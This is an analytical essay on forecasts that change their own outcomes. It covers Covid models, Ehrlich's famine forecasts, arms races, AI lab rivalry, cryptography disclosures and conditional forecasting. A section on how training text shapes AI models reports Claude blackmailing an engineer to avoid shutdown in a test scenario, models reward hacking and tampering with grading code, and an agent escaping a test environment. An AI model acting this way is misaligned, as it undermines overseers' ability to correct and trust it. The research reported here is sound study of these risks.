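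Subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000 greatly exaggerates what the British government achieved, because so many people would have stayed at home anyway. But voluntary caution might not have been enough. Phone records measure movement, not infections, and people who stay at home in March may tire of it by May.

### Did the report itself change the epidemic?

People who stayed at home may have been responding to the Imperial report, to reported case numbers or to television pictures from Italian hospitals. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) looks for the report's influence on scientific advisers, ministers and the public.

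Early in March, the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, gave ministers a list of possible measures and left the choice to them. On 18 March, two days after discussing the Imperial report, SAGE made a single recommendation, to close the schools. One of the report's graphs showed demand for intensive care far above the number of beds, and some advisers may not have grasped the size of the gap before they saw it. Ministers abandoned their mitigation strategy on the day the report appeared, and within days they had adopted almost all the measures it recommended. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the report's influence on advisers and ministers well documented, and its direct influence on the public more speculative.

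Ministers received other news in the same week. According to Ferguson's statement, health service representatives told SAGE on 13 March that every mitigation scenario would overwhelm the hospitals many times over. *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022), a study of British newspapers, found that modellers, officials and journalists at first all stressed how uncertain the projections were, which helped to justify waiting. The emphasis shifted as public pressure for action grew. The report probably hastened a change of policy that was already coming.

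Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that the report did not defeat itself, because its figures were conditional forecasts. The report helped determine which of its scenarios the country came closest to, but this did not make the others false. They cite a proposal by Joseph Friedman and others to judge such models by the difference they project between acting and not acting. That difference is the right quantity for a government to consider, but measuring it requires estimating what would have happened without the policy.

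The report made the surprising projection that adding school and university closures to the best mitigation package would raise deaths from about 260,000 to about 360,000. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern. In the model, closures suppress the first wave, leaving more people to catch the virus in a later wave that reaches the elderly after their protection ends. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later simulation of 74 countries using data from 2020 to 2022, estimated that closures increased deaths by 7% in Britain and reduced them by 73% in Thailand. The British estimate agrees with the report on the direction of the effect, but both results come from simulations.

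### The dispute over one week

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2025 report on political decisions concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, and that restrictions imposed sooner still might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* says that the 23,000 figure comes from modelling by Ferguson's own team and amounts to 48% of first-wave deaths. The critics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complain that the inquiry treated a speculative simulation as fact.

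If deaths in the wave are proportional to the number of people infected when lockdown begins, locking down a week earlier would halve them if infections doubled just once during that week. Rice and colleagues suggest that cases were doubling about every three days in early March, which would have multiplied them by five in a week, though growth had probably slowed by the middle of the month as people became more careful. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls it "simply not credible" that one week could have made so much difference, but the arithmetic makes it more plausible than that. The critics have a better point about independence, since the inquiry used one team's model to judge the government's response to that team's warning.

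UnHerd also cites a study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier, and argues that, without locking down, Sweden avoided the losses modellers had predicted for it. Swedes did change their behaviour, but by less than other Europeans. They spent about 20% less time away from home, compared with about 70% less in Spain. Sweden's death rate in the first half of 2020 was lower than Britain's but roughly ten times Norway's, so how well Sweden appears to have done depends heavily on the country it is compared with. Comparing lockdown dates is also problematic, because governments often acted early when they had most reason to be afraid.

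The inquiry's evidence also shows officials mistaking a central estimate for an extreme one. Ferguson's team published its first fatality estimates on 10 February, but SAGE did not adopt a rate of 1% for planning until the end of the month. Officials then labelled it part of a "reasonable worst case", although the modellers expected roughly that rate. Ferguson suspects that the label encouraged ministers to expect a milder outcome, and that this contributed to the delay.

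### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by writing that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines did occur that decade, notably in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, but historians usually put the deaths in the millions.

Ehrlich predicted that people would starve despite any government response. His forecast would therefore have been wrong even if the book had inspired a successful rescue.

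The work that averted the predicted famine had begun before Ehrlich's book appeared. Norman Borlaug started breeding high-yield wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India imported large quantities of the new seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Earlier fears of famine had helped to motivate the breeding and imports and attract money for them, so warnings of this kind may have done some good, even though Ehrlich's came too late to have prompted the work.

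Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth but wrong about food. He said that the world's population, then about 3.5 billion, was on course to double in roughly 35 years, and it took a little over 40. He also thought that farmers could not feed so many people, and they did. In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended *The Population Bomb* as having drawn attention to a real problem, and said its worst flaw was that it was too optimistic about the future. But a disaster in some later century would not make a forecast about the 1970s correct.

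### Do forecasters underrate how people will respond?

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argues that people too often expect societies to walk into disaster without trying to avoid it. He says they do this because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and because speakers often blur warnings and forecasts. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the year-2000 problem.

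Ehrlich fits this description well, but the ozone, Ebola and Imperial figures fit it badly. In those three cases, the alarming number came with an explicit assumption that nobody would respond, which many readers mistook for a prediction. Some of what looks like bias in forecasters is therefore a mistake by the people who quote them.

Forecasters who tried to predict what would happen in 2020 erred in both directions. Yang and colleagues report that simple epidemic models greatly overpredicted American infections because they left out voluntary caution. Two prominent forecasts that fitted curves to the data, one from the University of Washington and one from a White House economist, greatly underpredicted deaths. Both showed the American epidemic effectively ending before June.

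Readers of Schubert's essay responded with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied such cases, and claimed only that people expect them more often than they happen. Disasters that followed specific warnings are more telling examples. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans and killed tens of thousands of people. Thirteen months later, the city's flood defences failed in Hurricane Katrina, and more than 1,000 people died. In September 2020, SAGE advised the British government to impose a short lockdown to control a second wave of Covid-19. Ministers refused, and had to order a longer one in November.

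Examples cannot settle the question, because what they show depends on how people collect them. Suppose forecasters give 100 dangers a probability of 50% each, and 50 of the disasters happen, so the probabilities were right. A writer who collects failed predictions will find 50 disasters that never came and conclude that forecasters underrate human ingenuity, while a historian who starts from disasters will find 50 that somebody foresaw and conclude that nobody listens. To test Schubert's claim, researchers would need a complete list of forecasts from some period, with their probabilities and their assumptions about how people would respond. One reader of the essay suggested gathering a representative sample of such forecasts but admitted that it would be hard.

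Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A danger may move too fast, be hard to see or seem less pressing than everyday concerns. Those who could stop it may be in conflict or may each wait for others to act, and the problem may be harder to solve than anyone thought. These conditions are more useful than an estimate of average bias because readers can use them to judge which warnings to discount. CFCs were easier to address because only a few companies made most of the world's supply, and they could develop substitutes. Covid spread so fast in the spring of 2020 that a government that hesitated for a week faced a much larger epidemic. Schubert suspects that people don't distinguish enough between such cases, and so expect too much sleepwalking in some and too little in others.

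### Why successful prevention looks unnecessary

People make the opposite mistake when no disaster happens and they conclude that nobody needed to prevent one. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox. Their usual example is the year-2000 problem, though it is an awkward one because some of the spending on fixes probably was unnecessary.

The mistake grows with time. Suppose the town's dam has a 30% chance of failing each year if it is weak and neglected, 5% if it is weak but maintained, and 1% if it is sound. The town starts out thinking the dam is equally likely to be weak or sound, maintains it for ten years, and sees no failure. The town should then lower its probability that the dam is weak from 50% to about 40%. But a new mayor who forgets about the maintenance, and reasons as though the dam had survived ten years of neglect, will put that probability at only 3%. The mayor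 will then see no reason to keep paying for maintenance, and if the dam is weak, stopping will raise the annual risk of failure from 5% to 30%.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, observe that people miss the errors in a self-fulfilling forecast because it comes true. Conversely, a warning that prevents a disaster looks mistaken even if it was sound, and forecasters who then "correct" it will understate the next danger. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think this may have happened in Britain, where the belief that the spring projections had been too pessimistic was possibly one reason ministers resisted a second lockdown in the autumn.

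Voters seem to make the same mistake. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US government disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although the study estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

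## When does a warning make the danger greater?

If voters neglect preparation, people who fear a catastrophe have good reason to make their warnings louder and more detailed. But some warnings make a disaster more likely, as the rumour about Merton's bank did. Warnings about powerful technologies can do this in at least four other ways. They can persuade rivals to build the technology first, or teach someone how to cause the harm. They can inspire safety work that makes more dangerous systems practical. They can also become part of the text from which an AI model learns how to behave.

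### Racing to be first

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The following March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235. They could think of no shelter that would withstand such a weapon, and told the British government that the best answer to a German bomb was to have one too. British officials came to agree, and their findings helped persuade the Americans in 1941.

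Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Its army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, began in earnest the same year. Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States used the bombs on Japan, which had hardly figured in the original warnings. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

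Physicists in several countries had known about nuclear fission since early 1939, so some government would probably have built a bomb eventually. Fear of Germany mainly caused the bomb to be built sooner, during a world war.

The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up missile production early in 1961. That September, using photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that decade, said in 1967 that the country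 would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Generals and members of Congress had other reasons to want missiles, so fear of the gap explains only part of the build-up. But the false warning helped to create a danger by contributing to the American lead, which was one reason the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

Similar reasoning appears in the early records of the AI industry. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. In a 2017 email, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled Musk's fear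 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. Both emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

In 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate its development. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in the technology, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on extinction risks, led its first large round of investment.

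The founders' emails are better evidence of their motives than anything they said later, because they wrote the emails privately at the time, although Altman was also courting a rich backer. The emails show that fear of AI influenced who built it. It is harder to establish whether that fear made AI arrive much sooner. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. AI's obvious commercial uses would also have attracted investors who had never heard of the danger.

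Other warnings have led rivals to hold back. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers did so until a conference the next year agreed on safety rules. Fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric nuclear tests. A more recent warning concerned mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) reports that many of the scientists pursuing basic elements of mirror life publicly abandoned the work and explained the danger in *Science*. But agreements can also hide a race, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded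 its programme.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement for AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability. It argues that cautious companies will fall behind without common rules. It says that in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

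The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one did not. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The founders who once concluded that nobody could stop the race now say everyone should agree to slow it. So far they have offered a principle, whereas the test-ban treaty named the tests that had to stop, and other countries could detect violations from the fallout.

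### Evidence that is also a recipe

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about extinction. One is that strong arguments tend to avert the danger. Another arises because the most direct way to show that something could destroy humanity is to describe, step by step, how it would happen. Each added step makes the argument more convincing, but also more useful to someone who wants to cause the catastrophe. For example, instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would prove that such bombs are possible, but nobody should publish them.

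Responsible people leave their arguments vague to avoid giving out a recipe for harm, and critics dismiss the arguments for being vague. Nielsen recalls an AI investor complaining that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong, but Nielsen thinks their vagueness should be celebrated. However, readers cannot tell whether someone is withholding a recipe or doesn't have one, so vagueness also shields weak arguments from scrutiny.

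A warning can increase a danger even if it gives no instructions, because it can show people where to look. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was so simple that he preferred not to explain it. McPhee published Taylor's remarks in a book, and Nielsen reports that they prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for homemade bombs. So far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy these weapons were to make.

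Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

A recent warning about cryptography shows how far people can warn of a danger without making it greater. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move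 faster to post-quantum cryptography. This newer kind of cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics, which the findings do not affect. Both companies now plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The warning can work without the evidence because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. A bank can replace the methods an attack might break without knowing how the attack works. Most warnings of catastrophe lack a remedy that works without such details. Vaccine makers, for example, would need to know a good deal about an engineered virus to defend against it.

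Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains how outsiders can check such claims. The HAWK attack recovers secret keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The AES attack is only a speed-up, which is harder to check. A computer-verified proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that its opening statement describes the right problem.

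Outsiders can do neither with the December findings. They have to trust the companies about how serious the weaknesses are and how soon somebody else might find them. Caution is reasonable because both companies benefit from looking capable, but they are also bringing forward an expensive change to their own systems, which they would be unlikely to do for show. *The Record* reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. This is reassuring evidence that the weaknesses exist, though it requires readers to trust the agency as well.

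Vague warnings are also easy to misread. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices of 2 December. The National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method, which matters more for state secrets than for online purchases, but readers had to work that out for themselves. The joint statement also did not say whether the discoveries affected the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin uses to prove who may spend a coin. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings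 rattled markets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

If the attack is practical, the companies could prove more without revealing how it works by recovering a secret key chosen by a sceptic and publishing it. But this would show everyone which algorithm to attack. Knowing that a weakness exists, and roughly where, would save a rival laboratory part of the search.

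### Safety work that lets developers go further

A warning can also increase the danger even when it succeeds in making people work on safety. Practical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, made chatbots attractive to customers, investors and governments, and so sped up the development of more powerful systems. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist remarks. Nielsen argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. He compares alignment work to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

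Experiments support part of this claim. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped to develop, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. But the method's effect on the pace of AI depends on what companies would have done without it. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, has argued in an essay that simpler techniques would have worked nearly as well, so withholding the method would have gained little time. Nielsen admires the essay but thinks it only partly confronts the problem.

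Nielsen also objects that safeguards are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. On this view, safety work speeds up every developer but restrains only the careful ones. People who fear superintelligence can then either do practical safety work, which may be the only way to build safe systems, or refuse because it hastens a disaster it probably won't prevent. Nielsen calls this an alignment dilemma and is torn between the two options.

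Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give a starker argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so a friend should refuse, because a fall from four feet will only break a few bones. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
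2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant and classify the replies by the premise each one rejects. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. "Mitigators" reject the second because they think people can limit the damage from a failure. "Holists" say that the first failure isn't all that matters, because AI may do enough good beforehand to compensate or because a large accident may teach more than a small one. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to the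 third premise, but it fits the second better, because a holist can agree that AI will be more powerful when it first fails but deny that the world will be worse for it.

Cappelen and colleagues respond to the optimists that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also argue that safety, unlike destruction, requires precision, just as hitting the centre of the bullseye is far harder than hitting the dartboard. If AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, chance will sometimes put harm ahead, and one such moment may be enough for a catastrophe. These are good reasons to expect an eventual failure if developers keep building more powerful systems forever, but they don't show that failure is certain if developers stop at some level, which OpenAI's proposed limits are meant to allow.

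Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of harm, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. A climber who is already high enough for a fall to be fatal should get the chalk. The argument is therefore weakest for the people most worried about AI, who think a system able to kill everyone is already close.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument follows events only as far as the first failure. Suppose AI passes through three levels of power, and that a failure would cause 1 unit of harm at the lowest level, 10 at the middle one and 100 at the highest. The expected harm then depends on whether an early failure makes developers stop:

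| Chance of failure at each level | Expected harm if the first failure ends development | Expected harm if development continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| 30% | 17.1 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 11.1 |

If the first failure ends development, safety measures that cut the chance of failure from 50% to 30% increase the expected harm, because they prevent small accidents that would have stopped developers before the highest level. The argument can therefore hold without its first premise, since even in the top row there is a 12.5% chance that nothing ever fails. But cutting the chance of failure to 10% reduces the expected harm. If developers carry on after an accident, every improvement in safety reduces it.

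Disasters have led people to abandon some technologies and improve others. After the airship *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, airlines gave up passenger airships. After several Comet jets broke up in the 1950s, engineers built stronger jets, and air travel grew. AI is more like the jet because it already earns its developers a great deal of money. That favours safety work, but it also suggests that a small disaster would not make people give up AI, as some had hoped it would.

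### Writing that shapes AI models

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which include science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI might deceive people. If a model learns from these texts that AI systems typically behave badly, it may behave badly itself when it takes the role of an AI assistant. A warning about AI could therefore make AI more dangerous even if no human believes the warning.

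Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea in which models learned from scratch. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The models differed only in what they read about AI. One read ordinary web text and another read web text without most discussion of AI. In two more, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behaved badly or well. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered one good and one bad action. Some questions concerned the same situations as the invented documents, and the rest tested whether any effect spread further. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

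| What the model read | Situations in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points in the situations they described, and not at all in others (choosing at random would give a rate of 50%). Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, which extended to situations they didn't describe. Many of these documents described an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it, so writing about the danger isn't harmful in itself, and the effect seems to depend on how the AI in the story behaves.

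Companies give their models further training before releasing them, which could erase these differences. After such training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. However, some models given such text only late in training still behaved worse.

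The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In an earlier experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained existing Anthropic models on about 150 million tokens of invented documents. The documents said that Anthropic's model Claude often engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but they contained no demonstrations of it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents saying that Claude never did it lowered the rate to 3.5%. One of the smaller models showed no increase. Further, more realistic training removed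 most of the worst effects, including attempts to tamper with the code that graded the model's work.

Evidence from a released model is less direct. In an earlier test with an invented story, Claude often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that this behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, are more cautious and think that Claude's safety training did not cover such situations, so it relied on expectations that it had most likely learned from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that such training helps, but not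 that stories about evil AI caused the behaviour.

It isn't yet clear that any of this applies to the most powerful models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies had not tested whether the effects survive the training that teaches leading models to reason, or how they influence models doing realistic tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested models with up to 110 billion parameters and up to 1 billion tokens of added documents. It found that the documents could steer a model's motives in simple cases, but that there was too little public evidence to say confidently that the method solves the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

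Some people have concluded that writers should censor themselves. A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, argues from Hu and colleagues' results that publishing descriptions of how AI might cause harm may make AI more likely to cause it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI deceives its makers, disagrees. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more story makes very little difference, and that companies can remove such texts from their training data if the effect proves important.

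The experiments support this reply for individual writers. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens on badly behaved AI, equivalent to some 800,000 essays of 5,000 words, and the rate rose by six points in the situations described. All writing about AI combined may matter more, since removing most of it lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. But the filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as warnings, so it isn't known how much of the drop was due to removing the warnings. Developers can also add examples of AI behaving well, which worked better than removal in these tests.

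### Restraint or being first

The physicists of 1940 and the mirror-life scientists both heard convincing warnings about a technology they could build, but only the physicists expected a terrible loss if someone else built it first. Simple payoffs can show why this difference matters so much.

Suppose two rivals can each hold back or race to build a new technology. Being first is worth 10, and rivals who make the same choice each get 5 on average. Racing may also cause a disaster that costs each of them 20. At first they believe that the chance of disaster is 10% if one races and 20% if both do. A warning then persuades them that the chances are really 30% and 50%. It may also persuade them that a technology so dangerous must be very powerful, which doubles the value of being first. The table gives the expected payoffs:

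| Choices | Before the warning | Warning raises only the danger | Warning also doubles the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 each | 5 each | 10 each |
| One races | racer 8, other −2 | racer 4, other −6 | racer 14, other −6 |
| Both race | 1 each | −5 each | 0 each |

Before the warning, each side gains 3 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. If the warning raises only the danger, each side does best by copying the other, so both hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't. If the warning also doubles the prize, racing is again better whatever the other side does, so both race, knowing that there is an even chance of disaster.

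In general, a rival does better by racing if half the prize is worth more than the extra risk multiplied by the harm from the disaster. With a prize of 10, an extra risk of 25 percentage points is enough to deter the rival, but with a prize of 20 it takes 50. Mirror life offered little prize, so a warning about the danger was enough. The warnings about German physicists instead raised the estimated loss from coming second. If coming second means losing a further 10, a side whose rival is racing gains 8 by joining in, instead of 3.

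An agreement can change the payoffs by penalizing racing. Before the warning, a penalty of more than 3 would make both sides hold back, or more than 6 if inspectors catch only half of the violations. When the warning raises only the danger, the rivals need no penalty, but each needs good evidence that the other is holding back. OpenAI's proposal so far includes neither penalties nor inspectors.

More information about rivals does not always help, however. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Published perplexity scores would help companies see whether a rival was keeping within a limit, but would also show them how close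 the race was.

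## How do conditional forecasts deal with the problem, and where do they fail?

An engineer who doesn't know how a town will respond to a warning about its dam can give a conditional forecast, such as a 30% chance of failure without repairs and a 5% chance with them. If the forecast persuades the town to make the repairs, the 5% figure applies, and both estimates stay the same.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) sets out when this method is certain to succeed. In its simplified COVID-19 example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large wave of infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. As with the authorities who acted only on forecasts above 10%, no single figure can be correct, because a forecast above 50% prevents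 the wave and a forecast of 50% or less allows it.

The forecaster can instead give two probabilities for a wave, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Policymakers respond by choosing distancing, and no wave comes. Both probabilities are correct, and they would also have been correct if the policymakers had ignored them.

### When a correct forecast is guaranteed

Boeken and colleagues write F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome. The expression P(Y | do(F)) stands for the probabilities of the possible outcomes once the forecaster has published F. A single forecast is correct if

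F = P(Y | do(F))

which is the condition f(p) = p in another notation. A conditional forecast is correct if, for every possible action a,

F(Y | A = a) = P(Y | A = a, do(F))

The forecast still appears on both sides, so publishing it could still make it wrong. That cannot happen if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Suppose a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Then once we know which action people took, we learn nothing more about the outcome from the forecast. The forecaster has a fixed quantity to estimate and doesn't need to predict anyone's reaction.

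Their theorem assumes that we know which quantities influence which, but not how strongly or in what way. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if the action accounts for the whole connection between forecast and outcome. If there is some other connection, people might respond in a way that makes every conditional forecast wrong. A correct one may still exist, as it does for a single forecast when the response function is continuous, but the forecaster can't count on it.

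### Choosing with two figures

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, its probability is 30% without action and 5% with it, and the action costs 40. The expected losses are

without action: 0.30 × 1,000 = 300

with action: 0.05 × 1,000 + 40 = 90

so the government should act. An overall forecast of 7.5% would not settle the matter, because the action is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk by more than 4 percentage points, and the total doesn't reveal the size of the reduction. The government doesn't need either conditional figure to be exact, though. If both are three points too high, the difference between them is still 25 points and the decision is the same.

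Conditional forecasts may also make it easier for experts to be candid. According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. The essay suggests they fear that forecasts that assume new policies would weaken the public concern driving those policies. That explanation is a guess about their motives, but a scientist with that worry could publish forecasts with and without the policies side by side.

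### Influence through the wrong door

The original problem returns when a conditional forecast describes the action too loosely. Suppose the engineer forecasts the risk after "repairs", which could mean patching the dam, leaving a 15% risk, or rebuilding it, leaving 5%. The town will rebuild if the forecast is above 10% and patch otherwise. If the engineer announces 5%, the town patches and the risk is 15%, but if the engineer announces 15%, the town rebuilds and the risk is 5%. No figure for "repairs" is correct, because the forecast influences which kind of repairs the town makes.

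The engineer can solve this by giving separate figures for patching and rebuilding. But the number of figures grows quickly as the descriptions become more precise. A government that can adopt or reject each of ten measures has 1,024 combinations to choose from, and nobody will forecast them all. Forecasters usually choose a few scenarios and hope that what people do will resemble one of them.

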